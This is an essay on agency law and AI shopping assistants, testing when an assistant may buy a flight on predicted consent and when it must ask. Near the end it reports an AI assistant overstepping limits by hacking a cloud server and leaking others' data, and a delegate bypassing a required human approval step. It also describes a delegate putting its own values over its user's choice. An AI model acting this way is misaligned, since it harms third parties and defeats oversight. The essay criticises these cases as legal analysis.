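The next purchase must also resemble the earlier ones. If Ana accepted three 100-euro tickets to conferences she had registered for, that only weakly supports buying a 340-euro ticket to a conference that merely appears in her calendar. Her past acceptance counts only if she knew what she was accepting. If the provider had earned secret commissions on the earlier tickets, her silence would not excuse the commissions, because under section 8.06 a principal can consent to a conflict of interest only after the agent discloses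 the material facts.

No fixed number of approvals is enough to establish authority, and statistics and the law can lead to different conclusions. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen again. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and every underlying rate seemed equally likely at the start, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three acceptances out of three give 4/5, or 80%. This is lower than the assistant's 92%, yet three accepted purchases might already amount to an understanding between the principal and the assistant.

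Suppose instead that Ana has accepted fifty purchases and replies to the fifty-first, "From now on, check with me first." Counting that as one refusal, the formula gives 51/53, or about 96%, so an assistant that only updated its estimate would go on buying. But under section 3.10, her message ends the assistant's authority to buy without asking as soon as the assistant has notice of it.

#### Knowing the user very well

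A software assistant with access to Ana's messages, accounts and calendar could know more about her than any human assistant would. This knowledge can count under section 2.02, which refers to a reasonable person in the agent's position, with notice of the same circumstances. If she asks for a flight at a reasonable price, and the assistant knows that she is giving the opening talk and that every cheaper flight would make her miss it, 340 euros may be reasonable. The extra knowledge can also reduce the assistant's authority. If it can see that she has 400 euros left and that her rent is due tomorrow, it can't rely on what a less informed agent would have thought.

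Knowledge of the principal's wishes can't take the place of the principal's manifestation of assent. A husband of thirty years may predict his wife's answers almost perfectly, but that doesn't entitle him to sell her car. The same would be true of an AI assistant that estimated a 99.9% chance that its principal would agree.

Even at such accuracy, requiring a manifestation can inconvenience Ana, particularly if she can't be reached and the fare is rising. She can largely avoid this by telling the assistant, "Buy conference flights whenever you're at least 90% sure I'd agree." The estimate would then help determine the assistant's authority, because she had made it a condition of her instruction. If the assistant bought flights on its estimate without that instruction, the provider would have decided for her how much of her spending to leave to a model. She could check the 99.9% figure only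 against purchases the assistant had already made.

### Implied authority and value alignment

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow their users' values when the stated objective is incomplete. Suppose you ask a human agent to send a document by overnight mail so that it arrives by 10 a.m., and to spend no more than $100. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, the agent may reasonably choose UPS. But an agent who spends $150 has exceeded the limit and may have to pay the extra $50.

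The comparison helps because both ideas deal with what an instruction leaves out. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a common problem, in which someone leaves something they care about out of an objective and the system pushes that thing to an extreme. If Ana asked only for the cheapest flight, an AI delegate might choose one with three changes and a night in an airport. A well-aligned system should recognise that she wouldn't want this, and so should a reasonable human agent.

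Riedl and Desai expect alignment training to help with this kind of mistake, since it makes models better at following instructions and inferring what the instructions leave out. But they recognise that circumstances can make the right inference difficult. In one case they cite, a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A request for groceries might carry implied authority to buy eggs at the best price, but after an outbreak of bird flu the delegate would have to weigh a much higher price against going without a staple food.

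The comparison is weaker as an account of permission. Companies train models on examples of preferred responses and on judgements of which outputs are better, often using broad criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This may teach a model what people usually want, but implied authority depends on what a particular principal has made known. In version (d), a model trained to do whatever would please Ana might buy the ticket, but it would be acting without authority even if she were pleased.

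An engineer could reply that Ana values making her own decisions, so a properly aligned assistant would respect that. This is a good reason to train assistants to notice whether a user has asked for a search or a purchase. If the training worked, the assistant would behave much like a careful human agent. But it would still need to distinguish inferring that Ana wants to go to Lisbon from inferring that she has asked it to send her there.

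Riedl and Desai point out another difference, which concerns loyalty. They imagine a user who asks an AI delegate to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer identical ones, and the delegate chooses the more expensive one because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches the values the delegate was trained on. The user gets what she asked for within her budget, but a human agent who put his own values ahead of hers in this way would breach the duty of loyalty.

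The company that deploys the delegate may also instruct it to favour certain sellers. Riedl and Desai note that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. A company could use this ranking to protect the user, for example by forbidding purchases without confirmation. But if the company instructs the delegate to steer her towards a more expensive seller, the delegate is no longer interpreting her request as a loyal agent would.

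Riedl and Desai want alignment training to cover disclosure of whom the delegate represents, as well as loyalty. Disclosure matters because authority also affects third parties, while alignment research has mostly focused on the system and its user. The airline needs to know whom the assistant is buying for and whether that person has agreed to pay, and it can't learn either from how well the assistant's values match Ana's.

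## If the instruction is unclear, must the agent ask?

On a Wednesday, Ana writes to her assistant, "Book me a flight to Lisbon next Friday." Some people would mean the day after tomorrow, and others the Friday of the following week. The assistant estimates a 92% chance that she means the later date. She has clearly asked it to book a flight, but a reasonable person could read her message either way, so the test of reasonable meaning doesn't settle which day to book.

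### A reasonable reading protects the agent

The starting point in English law favours the agent. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, within a price limit, and said that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could find only about 400 tons at his price, and they shipped that. The merchant refused the sugar, but the House of Lords held that the agents' reading of his letter was reasonable and that he had to accept the shipment.

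An agent who "honestly and reasonably understands an instruction to bear a particular meaning" and acts on that understanding does not break the contract with the principal, even if the principal meant something else. The UK Supreme Court treats this as a general principle of agency in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023).

New York law applied the same rule. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 dispute about a cargo for Bombay and Calcutta, the court said the defendants would have owed the plaintiff nothing if he had used the disputed phrase in his own instructions to them, because a principal cannot disown an act that an agent did in good faith on a permissible reading of ambiguous words.

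A case from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, comes closer to Ana's situation. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), reported in the colony's law reports, the NLR, a London merchant, Samuel Weiss, telegraphed his agent in India, asking him to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was also meant to accept the renewed offer, and he did. The court held that Weiss was bound, and that the seller as well as the agent could rely on the agent's honest reading.

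The protection covers only readings that the words can fairly bear, and "find" doesn't ordinarily mean "buy". So it doesn't seem to cover the assistant in version (a), which bought a flight after Ana wrote "Find me a flight". In both cases the principal asked for an offer and the agent accepted it. But a merchant who asks a seller to renew an expired offer has already seen the terms and probably wants the goods, while Ana had seen no fare when she asked for a search.

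The rule makes sense because the principal chose the words and could have made them clearer. Outside agency, though, people who rely on an unclear statement often lose. In *Woodhouse AC Israel Cocoa Ltd SA v Nigerian Produce Marketing Co Ltd* (1972), cocoa buyers claimed that a letter from the seller let them pay less after the pound fell. The House of Lords held that a promise of this kind binds the person who made it only if it is clear and unequivocal. If it isn't, Lord Hailsham said, it makes no difference that the other side misread it and relied on it. The difference in treatment is understandable, because a buyer can protect himself by insisting on a clearer letter, whereas an agent has a job to do for the person who wrote the instruction.

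### When the agent should notice the problem

The agent is protected only if it acted reasonably, and sometimes the reasonable course is to ask. In European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2) (1983), Robert Goff LJ accepted that an agent will normally expect to act on instructions "without more". But if the ambiguity is patent (plain on the face of the document), he thought it might well be right for the agent to ask the principal to clarify it first, "if time permits", especially given "the facilities of modern communications". The UK Supreme Court quoted the passage with approval in 2023.

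Goff's wording is cautious, but lawyers treat it as a source of liability. A note by 39 Essex Chambers, a set of London barristers, lists failing to clarify objectively ambiguous instructions among the grounds on which a bank may be liable to its customer (*Philipp v Barclays Bank, the Quincecare duty and APP fraud*). According to the note, the court in Patel v Standard Chartered Bank applied the 1983 decision in 2001.

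An older banking case shows that senior judges can disagree about whether a problem with an instruction is obvious enough that the agent must ask. A man named Hilton telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held in 1926 that the mismatch should have led the bank to check with him. The House of Lords disagreed about the facts and found that the bank had not been careless. Neither court doubted that a bank must take reasonable care over unclear instructions.

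The duty concerns what the principal meant, not whether her decision was wise. Fiona Philipp, the customer in the 2023 case, told Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates after a fraudster convinced her and her husband that their savings were in danger. She argued that the bank should have refused to pay while it had reason to suspect fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because her instructions were clear. When a customer has unequivocally authorised a payment, the bank must make it promptly, and it is not the bank's role to judge the risks. So if Ana writes, "Buy the 340-euro non-refundable ticket on the 14th," agency law would not require the assistant to ask whether she has thought it through.

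#### Unclear instructions and open ones

Version (b), in which Ana asks for a flight "at a reasonable price", is less clear than that. She may have had no figure in mind and left the choice to the assistant. "Next Friday" is different because it has two possible meanings, and Ana intended one of them.

English law deals with such open instructions through the duty of care. The UK Supreme Court gives the example of a customer who tells a bank to transfer money but leaves the method to the bank. The bank doesn't have to ask which method she prefers, but it must choose with reasonable skill and care. Ana's assistant would likewise have to compare fares and check what people usually pay on the route. If 340 euros is an ordinary price, the assistant can probably buy the ticket without asking. If similar flights cost 180 euros, it has made a bad choice, which it could have avoided without asking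 Ana what she meant by "reasonable".

An instruction can leave one detail to the agent's discretion and be ambiguous about another. If Ana tells her assistant to "book a flight next Friday at a reasonable price," she is letting it decide what fare is reasonable. But "next Friday" could mean this coming Friday or the one after, and she hasn't left that choice to the assistant.

### The American version

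Under section 8.09 of the Restatement (Third), an agent must act only within its actual authority and must follow the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who acts on an instruction without being sure what it means therefore risks breaking both duties.

Under section 44 of the older Restatement (Second), an agent's authority to act on an ambiguous instruction depended on whether it should have noticed the ambiguity. If the agent had no notice of the facts that made the instruction ambiguous, it had authority to do what it reasonably believed the principal wanted, even if it was mistaken. If it should have realised that the instruction was ambiguous, it had authority only to do what the principal actually intended, except in an emergency.

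Goff asks whether the agent behaved reasonably before acting, so an agent who could easily have asked may be at fault even for a sensible guess. Under section 44, however, an agent who noticed the ambiguity could guess at its own risk. If Ana's assistant booked the later Friday, it had authority if she had meant that day but not if she had meant the day after tomorrow, whatever its 92% estimate.

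### What is left when a message takes a second

In the 1860s, a letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks. If the sugar agents had written to ask whether 400 tons would do, the price could have changed several times before a reply arrived. They had to guess, and it would have been harsh to hold them liable for guessing wrong.

"If time permits" was a real limit on the duty to ask when agents relied on ships and telegrams, but Ana's assistant can message her in a second, so it nearly always has time to ask. She may not answer in time, though, because she may be asleep, in a meeting or on a plane. If the fare expires in ten minutes and she hasn't replied after nine, the assistant is in much the same position as the agents in Mauritius, and a court could reasonably protect it if it then books on a fair reading of her words.

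The protection also remains when the ambiguity is hidden. Suppose Ana asks for a flight to "the Lisbon conference", her calendar shows one, and the assistant books it. She meant another conference in Lisbon that she had never mentioned to it. The assistant is still protected, even if it could have asked her quickly, because it had no reason to ask.

It may be harder to argue that software missed an ambiguity than that a person did. A busy clerk could read "next Friday" one way and never notice the other meaning. An assistant that assigns a 92% probability to one date and 8% to another has recorded both readings. Under either the English or the American approach, that record would be strong evidence that the assistant or its provider had notice of the ambiguity.

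This applies only if the 8% chance that Ana would not agree comes from doubt about what she meant. In version (b), the assistant may know exactly what she asked for and still put the chance that she would agree at 92%, because people sometimes change their plans or dislike an airline. An agent with an open instruction doesn't have to ask about all of this ordinary uncertainty over how a person will react. A provider that wants to know when its product should ask would need two estimates, one of what the user meant and one of whether she would like the result.

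### Working out whether to ask

The earlier comparison of expected losses included only two choices, buying the ticket or doing nothing, but the assistant could also ask Ana first. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, developed a model that includes asking in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want help scheduling a meeting. It then weighed the expected benefits and drawbacks to choose between going ahead, asking the user and doing nothing.

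For version (b), the comparison needs five numbers:

- *p*, the chance that Ana would agree to the ticket, is 0.92.
- *B*, the gain to her from having the ticket if she wants it, is 60 euros.
- *L*, her loss if she would have refused it, is the full 340 euros.
- *q* is the chance that the fare is still available when she answers.
- *c*, the cost of interrupting her, is 2 euros.

If the assistant buys now, the expected value is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* = 55.2 − 27.2 = 28.0 euros. If it asks first, the expected value is *qpB* − *c*, because Ana gains only if she says yes and the fare is still available. If she says no, she loses only the 2 euros' worth of attention.

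Asking is better when *q* is greater than 30/55.2, or about 0.54, so the assistant should ask unless there is a nearly even chance of losing the fare while it waits. This holds even when the estimate is as high as 92%, because the ticket costs much more than Ana stands to gain from it. Asking avoids buying it in the 8% of cases where she would refuse.

The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Buy now | Ask first |
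|---|---|---|
| Ana answers within minutes (*q* = 0.98) | 28.0 | 52.1 |
| Ana is on a night flight and few seats are left (*q* = 0.3) | 28.0 | 14.6 |
| A different model puts her agreement at 70% (*q* = 0.98) | −60.0 | 39.2 |
| She can cancel for 20 euros (*L* = 20, *q* = 0.98) | 53.6 | 52.1 |

The values are in euros. In the last case the assistant should buy the ticket without asking, because a mistake would cost Ana too little to justify disturbing her. The assistant may also be able to turn the first kind of case into the last if the airline will hold the fare while Ana decides. With the original numbers, a hold is worth up to about 25 euros.

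The model assumes that the assistant's estimate is accurate, and most of the other numbers are guesses too. An assistant can look up the fare, but it cannot directly measure how much Ana would gain from the trip or how much a question would annoy her. If a provider set *c* too high because it wanted its product to feel effortless, the assistant would ask less often than it should.

### Where the law departs from the calculation

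The formula does not include what Ana said, so with the same numbers, buying is worth 28 euros in all four versions of the example. Neither a favourable expected value nor a high estimate can create authority. The first legal question is whether her words allow a purchase, and the calculation is useful only if they do.

The two also give different answers when an ambiguity is plain. Suppose the assistant is 99.5% sure that by "next Friday" Ana means the later date, and the fare is certain to last until she answers. With the other numbers unchanged, buying is worth 58.0 euros and asking 57.7, so the calculation favours buying by 30 cents. But the ambiguity is obvious from her message, and the assistant can reach her at once and loses nothing by waiting. Goff thought an agent should ask in those conditions. A court might forgive the assistant for such a good guess, but it would want to know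 why the assistant hadn't sent her a one-line message.

In other cases the law is more permissive. When Ana can answer within minutes, asking in version (b) is worth 24 euros more than buying at once. But if 340 euros is a reasonable price, the assistant has authority to buy without asking because Ana gave it the choice, even though asking might have served her better.

Agency law sets a minimum for agents, and a provider can build an assistant that asks more often than the law requires. The calculation is a strong reason to ask before buying a non-refundable ticket that costs several times what the user stands to gain.

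### Too many questions

Asking about everything defeats the purpose of having an assistant, as Pochampally (2026) observes in *DelegationBench*, a set of tests of when AI delegates check with their users. Kolt asks in what circumstances and how often the delegate told to make $1 million should seek its user's consent, if it must do so periodically. At 2 euros a question, asking Ana about five details of her flight would cost 10 of the 60 euros she hoped to gain.

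A more serious problem is that people stop reading the questions, as Anthropic suspects many Claude Code users do. The calculation above assumed that Ana would refuse every ticket she didn't want. If she instead reads a fraction *r* of the questions and taps "yes" to the rest, asking is worth *q*[*pB* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L*] − *c*.

If she reads half of the assistant's questions and *q* is 0.98, asking is worth 38.8 euros, which is still better than buying now. If she reads none, asking is worth 25.4 euros, and the assistant would have done better not to ask. Asking breaks even when she reads about one question in ten, so it can be worthwhile even if she ignores most of them. But *r* probably falls as the number of questions rises, so a provider can't treat it as fixed.

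If Ana says "yes" without reading the question, she has still manifested consent, so the assistant would ordinarily have authority to buy the ticket. A provider could therefore protect itself by having the assistant ask about everything, leaving Ana responsible for all the requests she approved, though she read almost none of them. Her best reply would be that an agent must interpret her words reasonably, and that an assistant with a record of her approving forty requests in a row, each within a second, has reason to doubt that she read the forty-first.

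Even when a principal pays attention to the question, her confirmation can establish what she has decided without showing that she has the facts. Barclays telephoned Fiona Philipp before each of her two transfers, and both times she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. She understood the question, but the fraudster had deceived her about the reason for paying.

How the assistant asks therefore matters as much as how often it asks. Pochampally distinguishes asking for permission, such as "May I permanently delete this file?", from asking for a missing fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user means. Ana has already given permission to book, so the assistant only needs to ask which date she means by "next Friday". In version (a), it has all the facts it needs, so it should ask for permission to book the 340-euro fare.

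Asking for permission and information together causes trouble. In Pochampally's tests, whenever a model asked a question, the researchers replied with a plain yes and let it continue. That reply settled 97.5% of simple permission questions but was much less reliable when the model had also asked for information. If Ana's assistant writes, "Shall I book the 340-euro flight, and did you mean this Friday or next?", and she answers "Yes", it still doesn't know which Friday she means. "340 euros, non-refundable, Friday the 14th. Buy it?" would be better, because a yes covers the terms she is most likely to care about. Ana could also avoid some questions by giving standing permission for certain kinds of purchases.

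### The rules developers write

AI companies have begun to write down when their models should guess and when they should check. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making choices that people can see and reverse. It also wants Claude to be particularly cautious before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

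OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in late 2025, favours guessing somewhat more. The model should make its best guess about what people want and ask questions only when there is good reason to, because the harm from a wrong guess and the burden of asking both vary with the task. For work that a model does on its own, OpenAI adds an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers which smaller tasks the model may take on, what side effects and spending are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval.

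Both companies' rules are closer to Horvitz's calculation than to the law, because the decision to ask depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. Goff's test depends on how plain the ambiguity is and whether there is time to clear it up. Under all of these approaches, the agent should ask before buying a non-refundable ticket for an uncertain date. They could differ over a ticket that Ana can cancel for free. A developer may reasonably want the assistant to book the likelier Friday and tell her it has done so. But a human agent who could see two meanings and had the principal on the phone would be expected to ask which one she meant.

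OpenAI's scope of autonomy comes closest to agency law, because people have to agree on it beforehand. If Ana and her assistant had settled that it may spend up to 350 euros on conference travel but must check any unclear date, it could follow that instruction instead of having to judge for itself whether to ask. The companies wrote these rules to shape their models' behavior, but a model may not follow them consistently. Every model Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging whether someone else's proposed action needed approval.

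## May an agent depart from an instruction, or act without one, because the principal would approve?

In version (c), Ana told her assistant to book a flight under 300 euros. The limit is clear, so the assistant can't defend the 340-euro ticket as a reasonable reading of it. It can only argue that she would have agreed to the higher price if asked. This argument fails under the American test of authority because nothing she told the assistant supports it. However, some civil codes have a rule for agents who depart from an instruction believing that the principal would approve.

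### Departing from an instruction

Under section 665 of the German Civil Code, in *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, an agent may deviate from the principal's instructions if, in the circumstances, the agent may assume that she would approve if she knew the facts. The agent must first notify her and wait for her decision, unless delay would be dangerous.

The first half of this rule is very close to predicted consent. It also seems to protect an agent whose prediction was reasonable but wrong, since the agent only has to be entitled to make the assumption. But the assistant must predict what Ana would say if she knew the facts. She may have chosen a 300-euro limit because flights cost 250 last month. If a strike has since pushed every fare above 300, the assistant knows something she doesn't, and it might reasonably assume that she would raise the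 limit. If she chose the limit after looking at the same 340-euro fare, she already knew the facts, and the assistant would be overruling her.

The second half limits what the agent can do with the prediction. Unless delay is dangerous, the assistant has to send Ana a proposal and wait, even if it is 99.9% sure of her answer, whereas under the earlier expected-value calculation a high enough estimate could justify buying at once. The code doesn't define danger. A fare that is about to double might qualify, but if any possible price rise counted, an agent would almost never have to wait before buying a plane ticket.

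Under section 662, a German mandate is unpaid, which would exclude most professional agents. Section 675(1) therefore extends section 665 to paid contracts for services, or for producing a piece of work, that involve managing someone else's affairs. If Ana's provider has agreed to manage her travel for a monthly fee, it has the same duty to notify her and wait as a friend doing it for free.

Swiss law is stricter. Under article 397(1) of the *Code of Obligations* (1911), an agent may depart from instructions only to the extent that circumstances prevent the agent from getting permission and the agent "may safely assume" that the principal would have given it had she been aware of the situation. Suppose the fare will double in ten minutes and Ana is at her desk. The German exception for dangerous delay might let the assistant buy the ticket straight away, but the Swiss rule would require it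 to message her first, because nothing prevents it from asking.

The word "safely" also suggests that the agent needs more than a good chance of being right. Neither code sets a percentage, but an assistant that expects its principal to refuse about one purchase in twelve would find it hard to call its assumption of approval safe. A Swiss agent who departs from instructions without meeting these conditions may be liable for the resulting loss.

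#### The European model rules

*Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law* (von Bar, Clive and colleagues, 2009), known as the Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR), sets out more detailed rules. European legal scholars wrote it partly as a possible basis for future EU work on contract law. It has no legal force, but it covers several situations that the German and Swiss provisions leave open.

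Its part on mandate requires an agent to follow the principal's directions, but also to warn her if a direction conflicts with the purpose of the job or may harm her interests. If Ana sets a limit of 300 euros and no flight to Lisbon costs less than that, the assistant should tell her. If she keeps the limit, the assistant has to respect it.

An agent who learns something that calls for the principal's decision must ask her for a direction. If she doesn't give one, or the agent has to act before she can, the agent may rely on the "expectations, preferences and priorities" she might reasonably be expected to have. The agent must judge these from the information and directions gathered so far. Ana's limit is one of those directions, so an assistant that can't reach her should look first for a slower flight at 290 euros.

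von Bar and colleagues have a separate rule for acts outside the mandate. The agent needs a reasonable ground for acting on the principal's behalf, must have had no reasonable opportunity to discover her wishes, and must have no reason to know that the act is against them. This test doesn't require the agent to predict approval. An assistant that put the chance of approval at only 60% might pass if it couldn't reach Ana, while one that was 99% sure would fail if it could have asked her.

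### Acting with no instruction

In version (d), Ana gave no instruction. Civil law treats such cases as management without mandate, or *negotiorum gestio*. A typical example is a neighbour who sees water running out of a house and calls a plumber while the owner is abroad. The German Civil Code covers this in *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation*.

Under section 677, someone who acts for another person without instructions must act as that person's interests require, given her real or presumed will. If the neighbour knows that the owner wants her brother to handle all repairs, that is her real will, and he should ring the brother. If he knows nothing about her wishes, he has to work out what she would probably want.

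The agent therefore needs more than a prediction that the principal would say yes, because the act must also serve her interests. People agree to many things that don't serve their interests. Ana might well accept a tempting fare to a conference she has no time to attend, and a model trained on her past clicks would predict that she'd accept it.

Section 681 adds a duty to notify the principal as soon as feasible and, if delay isn't dangerous, to wait for her decision. The neighbour can turn off the water at once, but he should call the owner before he has her kitchen replaced.

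Section 679 lets an intervener act against the principal's will if she would otherwise fail to perform in time a duty whose performance is in the public interest, or a statutory duty to maintain someone, such as a child. It would probably cover someone who secures a wall that is about to fall onto a busy pavement after the owner has refused to do so. The exception protects the people to whom the principal owes the duty. It doesn't cover an intervener who merely thinks he knows better than she does what is good for her.

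English law has no general rule that lets an agent depart from an instruction, or act without one, because the principal would approve. Bowen LJ explained in 1886 that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs" (quoted in Vollans, *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*). English courts recognise some interventions in an emergency, but *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* treats the cases closest to *negotiorum gestio* (managing another person's affairs without being asked) as the least secure part of that law.

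### Emergencies in the common law

The English doctrine of agency of necessity developed around ships' captains who needed money or help far from home. In May 1986 the Choko Star ran aground in the River Paraná in Argentina with a cargo of soya beans and sunflower seeds. Her captain hired salvors on behalf of the shipowner and the cargo owners. The cargo owners objected that he hadn't consulted them and had chosen a European firm with no people or equipment in Argentina over local salvors.

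The salvors argued that the captain could bind the cargo owners to any reasonable contract, even if their representative was on board and he could simply have asked. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990). It held that the contract would bind the cargo owners only if the captain had been their agent of necessity. Both sides accepted four conditions for this:

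- Salvage help was necessary.
- It was not reasonably practicable to contact the cargo owners or get their instructions.
- The captain acted in good faith in the interests of the cargo.
- It was reasonable to enter into the particular contract.

Captains now have authority to make salvage agreements for the cargo, as Vollans notes. But none of the four conditions concerns whether the cargo owners would have approved, so the case still shows that English law gives agents little scope to act on a guess about the principal's wishes.

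The House of Lords took a more generous view of expenses in *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981). The Winson ran onto a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975 while carrying wheat to India. Salvors took 15,429 tonnes of the wheat to Manila and paid to store it under cover. The cargo owner knew this and gave no contrary instructions, but refused to pay for the earlier part of the storage. The salvors sued for $110,982 and won.

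In *China Pacific SA v Food Corpn of India (The Winson)*, salvors sought reimbursement for storing wheat under contracts they had made in their own name. Lord Diplock wanted to keep the term "agency of necessity" for cases about whether someone can create a contract between the owner and a third party. The case confirms that the salvors, who already had the wheat in their care, had a duty to preserve it and a right to recover the reasonable cost. They didn't have to show that they couldn't contact the owner. It was enough that the owner knew the situation and gave no instructions. According to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the UK Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in 2012 to shipowners left with a customer's cargo after their contract ended.

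Suppose Ana has entrusted her photographs to the assistant, and the storage plan is about to lapse. If the assistant warns her twice, gets no reply and pays three euros to keep the photographs for another month, its position resembles the salvors'. Buying her a flight is different, because the assistant isn't protecting anything she has placed in its care.

American law adds an emergency power to an existing agency. *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria*, a 1934 Rhode Island case, quotes the rule from section 47 of the original Restatement of Agency. If an unforeseen situation arises that the agent's authorisation doesn't cover, and communicating with the principal is impracticable, the agent may do what the agent reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in the agent's charge. The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*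 gives essentially the same rule.

Section 2320 of the California Civil Code, *Power to disobey instructions*, which dates from 1872, allows an agent to disobey when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with her. The Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) has almost the same wording. Unlike section 47, these statutes allow an agent to go against an express instruction. Their test is the principal's interest, whereas the test in the German and Swiss rules is her likely approval.

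### The tests applied to Lisbon

| Rule | What must the agent be able to assume or show? | What if the principal can answer in time? | Is urgency required? | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German section 665 | She would approve if she knew the facts | The agent must wait for her decision, unless delay is dangerous | Only to act without waiting | Before departing from the instruction, subject to the same exception |
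| Swiss article 397(1) | She would safely have given permission | The agent may not depart | Not separately | None in this article |
| DCFR, acts outside the mandate | There is a reasonable ground to act and no reason to know that she objects | The agent may not act | Not separately | The agent must report when the task is complete |
| German sections 677 and 681 | The act serves her interests, in view of her real or presumed will | The intervener must wait, unless delay is dangerous | Only to act without waiting | As soon as feasible |
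| English agency of necessity | The act is necessary, reasonable and in good faith | There is no authority | The act must be necessary | No separate duty, but the agent must seek instructions if practicable |
| Original Restatement, section 47 | The act is needed to prevent substantial loss | There is no emergency authority | The situation must be unforeseen | None in this section |
| California section 2320 | Disobedience is clearly in her interest | The agent may not disobey | There must be no time to communicate | None in this section |

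None of these rules lets an agent who could easily ask the principal act without asking just because the agent is confident of the answer. In version (c) as first described, the assistant bought the ticket without trying to contact Ana, and nothing suggests that she was unreachable or that the fare was about to disappear. The purchase therefore fails every test, however likely it was that she would have agreed.

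The result could change with the facts. Suppose Ana is giving the opening talk, a strike has pushed up all the fares, and she is on a long flight without internet. The only seat that will get her there on time costs 340 euros, and the airline won't hold it until she lands. Under German law, the assistant could argue that she would approve and that waiting was dangerous because she could lose the seat. It would also have a reasonable case under the Swiss rule if what it knew about the talk made it safe to assume her approval. Under Californian law, an agent could argue that missing the talk was clearly worse for her than spending another 40 euros.

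Agency of necessity would be harder to establish. Vollans argues that the strict test of necessity, more than better communications, is the main obstacle to applying the doctrine today. Missing a conference is less serious than having a ship run aground with its cargo. Section 47 also fits awkwardly because Ana's instruction did provide for the price, even if she hadn't foreseen the strike.

The assistant would have a much weaker case for buying a non-refundable ticket if the airline would hold the seat for a day or sell a refundable one. A Swiss agent may depart from an instruction only to the extent that circumstances prevent the agent from getting permission, and a hold would give Ana time to decide for herself.

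In version (d), the assistant doesn't know whether Ana wants to go to Lisbon, so it can't easily show that a non-refundable ticket serves her interests. It could easily have found out, and under section 681 it should have asked, "There's a conference in Lisbon in your calendar. Do you need a flight?" The assistant would have a better case for acting without instructions if Ana had already bought a ticket, the airline had cancelled the flight overnight, and the airline's offer of a free replacement would expire before she woke. Accepting the offer would cost her nothing and preserve a trip she had chosen.

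### The assistant that broke into a server

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a hypothetical case in which an assistant reasons explicitly about whether it can ask. IMDA convened a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community.

Alice wants her assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has given it a secure link to a document, stored by a cloud company, that contains her personal and credit card details. She has also told it to ask permission before sensitive or high-impact actions, such as making purchases or accessing sensitive data without her authorisation, unless she has explicitly instructed otherwise.

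At midnight the cloud service is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into the company's servers to get the document. This causes further downtime, and the assistant accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers later have their identities stolen. The assistant's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact action and would normally have consulted Alice, but judged that she was asleep and that the class might soon be full.

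That reasoning covers whether Alice could answer and how urgent the booking was, but not whether she would approve of breaking into a server, which would be the first question under section 665 and article 397(1). She almost certainly wouldn't approve of that to get a place in a class. Like Kolt, IMDA warns against taking such written reasoning at face value.

The assistant also departed from the instruction to ask. If Alice tells someone to check with her before doing anything drastic, and they can't reach her, the natural conclusion is that they have to wait. The instruction would be of little use to her if it didn't apply while she was asleep.

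Even if the assistant had correctly predicted that Alice would say, "Do whatever it takes," her approval couldn't have made the hack lawful. The document was hers, but the servers belonged to the cloud company and the other files to its customers. Alice had no right to break into the servers herself, so she couldn't give that right to an assistant. The rules on departing from instructions determine whether the principal can complain about what the agent did. Under the DCFR, for example, an act that passes the test counts as authorised only between the agent and the principal. The cloud company and its customers could therefore still complain, even if Alice had actually consented.

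The working group briefly considered agency law but focused on contract and tort. One of its members described a real incident in which an AI delegate had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed approval from the head of engineering to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the delegate found a way around the approval step without a break-in.

He might well have approved the fix, so this case is a more useful test of predicted consent than the hack. But the company required his approval so that a person would look at the change before customers received it, and even an accurate prediction of his answer couldn't replace that check. Under German law, an agent would have had to wait until he was back unless the bug was causing serious harm.

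### Can an assistant that can always send a message be unable to ask?

In the older shipping cases, whether an agent may act without consulting the principal depends on whether the agent can expect an answer in time. If the test were only whether the agent could send a message, Ana's assistant could almost never act on a prediction, because it can message her at any hour. In The Bonaparte (1853), which the Court of Appeal quotes, a captain had pledged the cargo to pay for repairs without consulting its owner. The Privy Council held that a captain must try to communicate if he can reasonably expect an answer "within a time not inconvenient" in the circumstances. Given the distance between Sweden and England and the time the repairs took, this captain should have written to the owner.

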